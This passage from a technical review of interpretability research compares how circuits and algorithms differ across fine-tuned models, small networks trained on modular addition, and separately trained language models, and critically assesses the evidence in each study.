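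Further tests suggested that these components do different jobs. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. The early neurons identified by weight patching were important in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons create an instruction signal, the middle heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

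Weight patching may have understated the importance of heads because it replaced only each head's query and output weights. It left the key and value weights unchanged because several heads in these models can share them. It would therefore miss any changes that instruction tuning made to a head's keys or values.

They also traced which neurons feed into the top 20 heads found by activation patching. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, depending on the model. The tracing score and weight patching both measure the effect of the same weight changes, so the two sets of neurons are less independent than they look.

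When Sun and colleagues restored the early neurons found for one instruction, the model usually recovered more on that instruction than on the others. The model seems to use the same general division of labor for all six tasks, but partly different neurons.

Exact weight patching is slow. It took about 25 hours for the neurons of the 3-billion-parameter model, while a gradient estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the exact method took 20 days, and the estimate found only 49% of the same neurons.

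Patching one component's weights can also miss changes that work only in combination. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) measures this kind of dependence between early and late layers by running all four combinations of base and fine-tuned halves. Here are some invented accuracies:

| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 40% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned early layers | 50% | 70% |

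The new late layers add 5 points when they follow the base early layers and 20 points when they follow the fine-tuned ones. The 15-point difference measures how much the effect of the late change depends on the early one. If a researcher tested the new late layers only in the base network, those layers would seem to matter little.

### Patching only the directions that changed

Researchers can also patch part of an activation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The base model answered 36.3% correctly and failed mostly when the number of months was large.

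Two adapters were trained on the easier questions. The one trained on the right answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. The other was trained without answers, to move the model's internal representations of the month and the number of months toward an ideal shape, in which values lie at regular points around circles. It raised accuracy to 73.3%.

They then compared the base and fine-tuned models' activations at layer 18, at the last token of each question. A singular value decomposition of the differences gave the directions along which the models differed most. If h₀ is the base activation, h₁ the fine-tuned one, and V a matrix whose columns are the top k directions, the patched activation is

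h = h₀ + VVᵀ(h₁ − h₀).

For example, if h₀ = (1, 2) and h₁ = (4, 2.5), patching only along the first coordinate gives h = (4, 2). The table shows the base model's accuracy after patching.

| Directions patched | Source trained on answers | Source trained on internal shape | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
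| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Full fine-tuned model, no patching | 71.9% | 73.3% | |

Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions recover about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned performance. This figure is the patched accuracy divided by the fine-tuned accuracy, and the unpatched base model already scores about half on the same measure. The 16 directions recover 82% or 88% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models.

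Some recovery was almost guaranteed because each adapter changed only one MLP block, in layer 3 or 4, so both models had the same weights from layer 18 onward. Copying the entire activation at the last token would have left only the differences that reach later layers from earlier tokens. The informative result is that so few of the 4,096 dimensions are enough.

The random directions are an easy comparison because 64 of them would contain, on average, less than 2% of the squared difference between the models. A harder test used the same 16 directions but inserted values from other questions. Accuracy was 59.8% for one adapter and 56.4% for the other when the values came from a question with the same sum (June plus four gives 6 + 4 = 10). It fell to 19.1% and 13.8% when they came from a question that added the same number of months to a different starting month. The directions therefore seem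 to represent mainly the sum.

Patching the 14 dimensions that the second adapter's training had targeted raised accuracy only to 37.3%. The training had improved those representations, but most of the benefit reached the later layers through a clearer representation of the sum in other dimensions. The base model's later layers can use this clearer representation even though its earlier layers don't compute it.

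Researchers can also study such differences without patching them. Crosscoders learn one set of features for two networks, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) identifies words that the differences make more likely. These words can suggest what the fine-tuning was about, but researchers still need a patch to show whether a difference affects a particular task.

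### Whole layers and preference tuning

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used cross-model patching to look for the effects of preference tuning, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred. The measure was

margin = log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response).

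Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time. The margin rose most when the copied activations came from the middle layers, especially layer 8, and rose little when they came from the early or late layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment lies in a small set of directions in the middle of the network.

A late-layer patch gives the base model a nearly finished version of the tuned model's output, so it should close most of any gap between the two models' margins. If the patch had little effect, the margins may have been similar to begin with. The peak in the middle layers would then be hard to explain as an effect of tuning.

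Chaudhury also reduced the tuned activations to their four largest components before patching them, and the margin rose by about as much as with the full activations (161.6 versus 160.3). Four numbers per token can hold very little information about a text, so this patch should have made the model much worse at predicting either response. The rise in the margin may partly reflect that damage. For example, a damaged model loses more log probability on a longer response, so the margin would rise whenever the rejected response was longer.

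A regression meant to confirm the role of layer 8 is also hard to interpret. Layer 8 was the only layer with a nonzero weight, but the weight was negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the models at that layer predicted smaller gains. The study is weak evidence that alignment is localized, because it used only one pair of models, which differ in more than preference tuning.

### Neurons common to text and vision-language models

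Two networks can also each be trained further from the same original. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images. Both have the same underlying language model. The paper defines a "neuron" as a row or column of a weight matrix in an attention layer or MLP block. A neuron counts as active if zeroing it changes the model's output embedding by more than a set amount on every test problem.

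Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one of the two models, 4,703 were active in both, a Jaccard overlap of 74.5%. Most of the shared neurons were in the matrices that compute attention keys. If those matrices are small, two sets of neurons concentrated in them would overlap more by chance than two sets spread over the whole network, so the overlap expected by chance has to be calculated separately for each kind of matrix.

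Cui and colleagues then zeroed the shared neurons in three vision-language models. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, fell to 0.0 in all three. Zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and matrices lowered it less. They conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for inference and specific to it.

The result is much better evidence that the neurons are necessary than that they are specific. An accuracy of exactly zero suggests that the models may have stopped giving usable answers, as happened in Qin and colleagues' experiments on critical neurons. The selection rule also favors neurons that the models need for every input, because it picks those with a large effect on the output for every problem, regardless of whether the answer is right. Showing specificity would require the models to keep working on ordinary text without these neurons.

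Cui and colleagues also moved some of the math model's weights into the vision-language model, changing only the shared neurons. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for MathVista solutions from 37.5 to 42.1, but the scores of three models from other families changed by less than one point. The other merging methods they compared also modified the shared neurons, so testing whether those neurons matter for the transfer would require making the same kind of change to neurons the models don't share.

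They also report some overlap between models with different language backbones and suggest that certain neurons may be universal. If they matched those neurons by position, the overlap is poor evidence for universality.

### One network at different points in training

Checkpoints from one training run also share an origin. Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint they examined, they searched for the circuits that perform four tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a sentence with a later year, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

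The clearest changes were in Pythia-160m. Besides the name-mover that stopped copying names, the "successor" heads changed. These heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 5.9 (head 9 of layer 5) was the main successor head for much of training but lost this behavior near the end, as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the year task stayed stable throughout.

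The steps of the indirect-object algorithm kept their importance despite such changes. Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each step as a ratio:

effect of ablating the heads for that step / effect of ablating every head that could influence the same target.

At each checkpoint, they chose the heads that then behaved like name-movers, S-inhibition heads and so on. The ratios therefore can't show that a replacement head encodes its output in the same way as the old one. Cross-model patching between checkpoints could test that, for example by replacing head 11.0's output with head 5.9's output from an earlier checkpoint. But these heads are several layers apart, so the patch would have to allow for any change in how the residual stream encodes the same information.

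The circuits for other tasks were not always stable. The pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably late in training, and the number of components in the circuit for a given task could fluctuate. Larger models generally had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and average circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

Tigges and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, which do not share an origin. Name-movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models that learned the indirect-object task, and the main steps of the algorithm were similar. Unlike the circuits in some larger models, Pythia-160m's circuit had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name.

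## Small networks trained separately on the same arithmetic

Tigges and colleagues compared the main steps of the indirect-object algorithm across Pythia models, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a network might do that task. Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, usually addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and taking the remainder after division by p. Mathematicians know exact solutions to this task. Researchers can test a network on all p² possible questions and train hundreds of copies from different random starting weights. The networks are also small enough that researchers can often work out the learned algorithm.

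### Adding angles

One solution places the numbers on a circle. The number x becomes the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding p to x adds k full turns, so numbers with the same remainder after division by p land on the same point.

Suppose a network has computed the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Multiplying them gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

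cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network can then score each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, that happens only at c = a + b mod p.

Take p = 7 and the question 5 + 4, whose answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° from the next, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, or 102.9° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. The table gives the score of every answer at each frequency. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the scores of 3, 2 and 1.)

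| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the right answer then leads the next-best one by only 0.38. With frequencies 1 and 2 together the lead is 1.60, and with all three it is 3.5. The three frequency columns contain the same numbers in different orders, so the task doesn't favor any one frequency.

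### Removing a frequency

To test whether a network uses frequency k, a researcher can remove it from the activations. Let h(a, b) be one neuron's activation on each of the p² questions. The amounts of the two waves in it are

C = (2/p²) Σ h(a, b) cos(w(a+b)) and S = (2/p²) Σ h(a, b) sin(w(a+b)),

and the altered activation is

h(a, b) − C cos(w(a+b)) − S sin(w(a+b)).

For example, removing the frequency w₁ from a neuron that computes 3cos(w₁(a+b)) + 0.5cos(w₂(a+b)) leaves only the second term. Doing this to every neuron removes the frequency wherever the network stores it, so researchers can run the same test on two networks without matching their neurons.

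Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this kind of ablation on a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the questions for p = 113. The network fitted its training questions early but needed around 10,000 passes through the data to answer new ones, a delay researchers call grokking. Of 56 possible frequencies, it relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any of these from the logits greatly increased the error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

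They got a similar result one step earlier, in the MLP block. The network could do the task with only ten directions in the block's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Without those directions, it did worse than guessing.

These tests show which waves the answer depends on, but they act too late in the network to show how the network computes those waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) removed frequencies from the weights that read the inputs and let the rest of the network recompute. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and added numbers modulo 31, which allows 15 frequencies. Removing the six strongest reduced accuracy on new questions to 19%, compared with 62% after removing six at random.

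### A family of solutions for many tasks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the same method appears in a wider class of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

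Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices matches combining two elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr is again the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the angle method is a special case.

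A group usually has several basic representations, each of which could support its own circuit. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random starts each, and concluded that all of them used this method. But the networks learned different representations. In 50 runs on reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, though some learned more. None learned the one made of 6 × 6 matrices. Transformers also learned fewer representations than simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, since the networks shared a family of circuits but used different selections from it.

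Researchers disagree even about the method the networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Stander and colleagues that trained networks on reorderings under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. The 2024 study found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can divide, as whole numbers divide into even and odd.

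In the main network of the 2023 study, removing the directions that carry the larger representation of the combined element ab raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55, above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. This shows that the output depends on those directions, but the neurons might compute what those directions carry without multiplying matrices.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found what looked like two algorithms for modular addition itself. They called the method of multiplying sines and cosines the clock. The pizza method instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

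midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on a + b, so for a given answer all the midpoints lie on one line through the center, and the network has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock needs multiplication. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor makes the pizza less sure of some questions than others. These four questions all have the answer 2 when p = 7 and k = 1:

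| Question | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the center, where all the lines meet. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

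This difference is the basis of the main test for telling the two apart, which Zhong and colleagues call distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread of the right answer's logit among questions with the same a − b) / (its spread over all questions).

The spread is the standard deviation. In an ideal pizza network, the right answer's logit is the same for all questions with the same difference a − b, so q is 0. A typical pizza network had a q of 0.17 and a typical clock network had 0.85. For an ideal clock network, q is undefined (0/0) because the right answer's logit never varies. A high q therefore means only that a − b doesn't explain whatever variation there is.

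The second test compares how the logit responds to small changes in each input. A clock network multiplies its inputs, and a product xy changes at rate y with respect to x and at rate x with respect to y, so the logit should respond differently to each input. A pizza network only averages its inputs, so the logit should respond equally to both. The two responses were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network.

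The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed attention that depended more on the input to learn the clock algorithm. Many networks did not fit either algorithm cleanly. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions mostly unexplained.

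### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone allows several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both.

This theorem doesn't help directly when p is prime, because p has no smaller factors. The proposed approximate version uses neurons that are active on a group of candidates. With p = 7, a neuron that computes ReLU(cos(wx)) at frequency 1 is active when x is 6, 0 or 1. A neuron at frequency 2 is active when x is 3, 0 or 4, so only 0 is in both groups.

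They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds up the scores of m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus of one million, 13 are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

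McCracken and colleagues define the common algorithm very broadly. They count any neuron whose input follows a wave as picking out an "approximate coset", so finding wave-like neurons already guarantees much of their conclusion. Better evidence comes from a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors. With that modulus, all the designs they tested favored frequencies that divide the numbers into exact cosets, as the theory suggests. But one-layer networks without trainable embeddings learned about n/2 frequencies, far more than the algorithm needs, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

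A follow-up with several of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, makes a more specific claim about the shape of first-layer activity. Neurons that use the same frequency respond to each of the two inputs in a wave, and the two waves can be shifted by different amounts. The neurons' combined activity forms a disc (the pizza) if the shifts are equal, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if they are independent. Across hundreds of networks, the designs supposed to produce clocks and pizzas both formed discs, including two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Only networks that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, formed a torus.

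This is good evidence that clocks and pizzas start the computation in nearly the same way. It is weaker evidence that they are the same throughout, because Zhong and colleagues' tests measure the output, and later steps could still differ. The follow-up also places the torus and the disc in one class because flattening the torus gives the disc. But flattening loses information, because opposite pairs of numbers that are separate on the torus fall on almost the same point on the disc.

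### The same algorithm in different neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why separately trained networks differ in detail. It studied networks with 512 neurons trained on all the questions for p = 23. Every neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The paper proves, for a simplified network, that the frequencies in a neuron compete during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights comes to dominate. The random starting weights therefore determine each neuron's frequency, even when the network as a whole ends up with all of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also finds the frequencies spread evenly over the neurons in two-layer networks.

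Networks that use only a few frequencies can use different ones. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, any choice of nonzero frequencies works if the network has enough neurons with randomly shifted waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, which aren't smooth, also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. For other groups, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which representations a network will learn as an open problem.

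Sager and colleagues showed that the training procedure can change how many neurons carry out the algorithm. Ordinary training gives some neurons much larger updates than others. They rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received one of the same size, and measured the circuit by its effective number of neurons:

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2. The effective number rose from 154 to 254 of the 256 neurons, while accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

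The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is fairly strong. In both kinds of network, the sum of cosines fitted to the logits was enough to answer every new question correctly. It explained only 57% of the variation in the logits with ordinary training and 42% with equalized updates. But the logits of an ordinary and an equalized network were about as similar as those of two ordinary networks with different random starts.

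All the networks also had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, which rules out the pizza algorithm. This doesn't show that the networks use the clock algorithm, because they received their inputs side by side, and that arrangement produces a torus and removes the dependence on a − b.

Sager and colleagues removed neurons from both kinds of circuit, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The concentrated circuit stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, and the spread-out circuit until 20% were gone. The concentrated circuit also learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the data instead of 1,540, largely because it had nearly unused neurons available for the new task.

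### A claim of sharing has to name its level

Suppose network A adds modulo 7 with frequencies 1 and 2, and network B uses frequencies 2 and 3. Whether they share a solution depends on what one compares:

| What the networks are said to share | A test | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Zero the neuron with the same index in both | Unrelated effects |
| Frequencies | Remove frequency 1 from both | A's lead falls from 1.60 to 0.38, B's doesn't change |
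| The method of adding angles | Replace the logits with a fitted sum of cosines | Both still answer correctly |
| The function they compute | Compare their answers | Identical |

Claims lower in the table are easier to satisfy and predict less. Any two networks with perfect accuracy compute the same function, whatever happens inside them. A researcher who knows only that A and B both add angles can't predict which ablation will harm B. That prediction requires a claim about frequencies, and these two networks share only one of three.

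Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and McCracken and colleagues (2025) partly disagree because they compared networks at different levels. The first group compared the particular representations that each network learned, while the second compared a template that allows any of those representations. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms could both fit the same small network perfectly, so even comparing networks at the level of algorithms may give more than one answer.

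### What does not carry over to language models

Researchers can remove a frequency only if they already know that the network's activity consists of waves and have a list of every possible input. Neither condition holds for tasks such as finding an indirect object. For most language tasks, researchers also have no equivalent of the list of representations, so they can't tell whether two circuits are different members of one family or unrelated solutions.

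Each small network learns only one task. Weight decay shrinks weights that don't help, and training continues until it has removed most of what the task doesn't need. In a language model, the same components serve many tasks. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

Several results here also depend on design details, such as whether attention is fixed and whether the inputs arrive side by side. The size of a circuit depends on the training procedure too, an effect that Sager and colleagues did check in a language model. In a model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the units in the MLP blocks ended up nearly unused when the optimizer Adam applied weight decay as part of the gradient. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately, the share was 0.9%.

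## Language models trained separately and tested on the same task

Researchers have no list of possible solutions to language tasks, so they usually perturb each model on the same kind of prompt and look for components with similar roles. Their findings conflict on how much separately trained models share.

### Two earlier studies

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied how models match a verb to its subject. They compared several sizes of GPT-2 with two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Their measure was the ratio

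y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form).

After "The athlete", the right form is "confuses" and the wrong one is "confuse". They set one neuron to the value it would have after "The athletes" and recorded the relative change in y. If y rises from 0.010 to 0.015, for example, the neuron's effect is 0.5. (By their count, GPT-2 small has 768 neurons per layer, so these are not the hidden neurons of an MLP block.)

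Finlayson and colleagues repeated this for six sentence structures. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL seemed to have two mechanisms, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were next to each other. XLNet seemed to use one mechanism for every structure. The researchers had expected XLNet to treat the structures alike because it is trained to predict the words of a text in many different orders. This training is a plausible cause, but XLNet also handles attention differently. Larger versions of GPT-2 had mechanisms similar to those of smaller ones, but spread over more layers.

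Their patching of attention heads gave no consistent results. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes the overlap between heads as largely unexplored in causal studies of grammar.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text. Activation patching still worked and helped them find a small set of important attention heads and MLP blocks. Some "correct letter" heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as "third item", but this only partly explained the heads' behavior when the prompts included random labels. Because the study covered only one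 model, it shows that the methods carry over to a large model but doesn't establish whether any circuit does.

### One task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* reports the most detailed match between separately trained language models. It compares GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same design and number of parameters. The researchers translated the indirect-object sentences into Chinese and ran path patching on both models.

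Both circuits have duplicate-token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name-movers, which connect in the same way and carry out the steps in the same order. The heads' positions mostly differ. For example, the name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small and heads 8.9, 9.10 and 11.7 in the Chinese model. Since head numbers are arbitrary, a match in roles and order is the kind of match one can hope for.

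The two models' circuits differ in one role. The researchers found no counterpart to GPT-2 small's negative name-movers in the Chinese model. That model instead has a head that reads the duplicate-token heads' signal directly and lowers the logit of the repeated name, which helps the model answer correctly.

The Chinese model is also much worse at the task than GPT-2 small. It scored the right name above the wrong one on 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small, and gave the right name the highest score of all words on 57.5%, compared with 97.5%.

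This is good evidence that the same roles can develop from entirely different text. It is harder to say how close the match is, because the researchers looked for roles already known from GPT-2 small, which makes similarities easier to find than differences, and had no estimate of how much similarity to expect by chance.

They compared how often each head was active on different versions of the task in BLOOM-560M, a single model trained on many languages. The correlation was 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions, and 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task about verb tense. Repeating this for GPT-2 small and the Chinese model would require a way of pairing their heads.

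### Induction without attention heads

Mamba is a type of language model with no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, and updates it at every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes information from the current token and the few tokens before it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. The task was induction, in which the model should output B after a text of the form A B ... A. In a transformer, a previous-token head first adds information about A to the position of B. At the second A, an induction head attends to the position that follows the earlier A and copies its token, B.

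The researchers traced Mamba's circuit with path patching:

1. They replaced each layer's state just before the second A with its value from a text that had a different token in place of B. Layer 17 of the 24 layers had by far the largest effect.
2. Within that layer, the important information had entered the state one position after B.
3. At that position, the layer's convolution had combined information from both A and B.

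Both models therefore join two neighboring tokens and later use the first to retrieve the second. The task doesn't require this, since a network could instead find the earlier A and look one position to its right without storing the pair. The two models use completely different components to carry out these steps, and Mamba stores the pair one position later than the transformer does. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't know why. They also acknowledge that they judged the similarity of the circuits by eye rather than measuring it.

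*Finding Shared Circuits Across Neural Networks by Perturbing Activations* includes a measurement of how similar the two models' features are. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, ran a million tokens of web text through them, and found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in the other model.

| Comparison | Average highest correlation |
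|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

The middle row is a useful baseline that most studies lack. Changing the architecture seems to lower the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the random start does. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gives each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches. The features with the highest correlations tend to be simple ones that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

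Induction heads also appear in transformers from different developers. Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that a few such heads are necessary for induction in models with 124 million to about a billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which predicted the right token in only 1% to 5% of the test sequences before any ablation.

### Comparing two numbers in six models

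In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found less agreement on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They tested four Qwen models, one Llama and one Gemma, each right at least 98% of the time. They patched each head at the last token between prompts with the two numbers swapped. They also plotted activations along their two main directions of variation to find the layer where "yes" and "no" prompts separate.

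| Model | Three highest head scores | First layer whose input separates yes from no |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 18 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 25 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 23 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 19 of 28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 13 of 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | about 18 of 42 (partly) |

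Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models compute the answer in one or two heads about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the Llama and Gemma models, the answer is visible several layers before the highest-scoring head, which seems to amplify a signal that other components have already produced.

The head scores support this only for Gemma. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, compared with 1.7 times for Qwen2.5-7B, so by this measure Llama's computation is more concentrated. The answer appears 64% to 69% of the way through the Qwen models and 41% to 43% of the way through the other two, which is better evidence of a difference between the families. Even this could mislead, because a plot of the two main directions can miss a signal in another direction. Training a classifier on each layer's activations would be a stricter test.

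The match within the Qwen family is also looser than Bhardia and colleagues suggest. In the two smallest models, an earlier head feeds the two main heads, which influence separate neurons for "Yes" and "No". The strongest connection they list between heads scored 0.40 and 0.15 in those models but only 0.02 and 0.06 in the 4B and 7B models, though they say the branching is consistent across all four.

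How the models split up numbers might explain some of the difference between families, but not all of it. The positions of the digits imply that Llama reads a four-digit number as two tokens, while Qwen reads each digit separately. Gemma also reads each digit separately, yet its answer appears as early as Llama's. Model size or instruction tuning could also contribute, since the Llama and Gemma models were the two largest and both were instruction-tuned.

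### Four tasks in three models

Xu tested more tasks on three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a "mixture of experts" model, which has 64 alternative MLP blocks in each layer and sends each token through eight of them. Its training data is similar to OLMo's.

Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu did the same with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. The table gives the results for the indirect-object task in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random sets in brackets.

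| Model | Normal accuracy | Previous-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Name-movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |

The most important heads are previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name-movers in OLMoE. Xu's table of random controls leaves out the previous-token heads, which had the largest effect. But that effect is probably not just general damage to the model, because removing the same heads did not affect Pythia's accuracy at completing a sentence with a later year.

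The difference between OLMoE and the other two models depends partly on the measure. OLMoE scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts some other word scores higher than both names. Removing its previous-token heads raises accuracy by 26 points, and almost all of that gain must come from prompts where neither name had scored highest. So accuracy partly measures whether OLMoE outputs a name at all.

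The logit difference compares only the two names, and removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cuts it from 3.95 to 0.95. By this measure, S-inhibition heads help all three models choose between the names. Xu reports the same figures but emphasizes the differences in accuracy.

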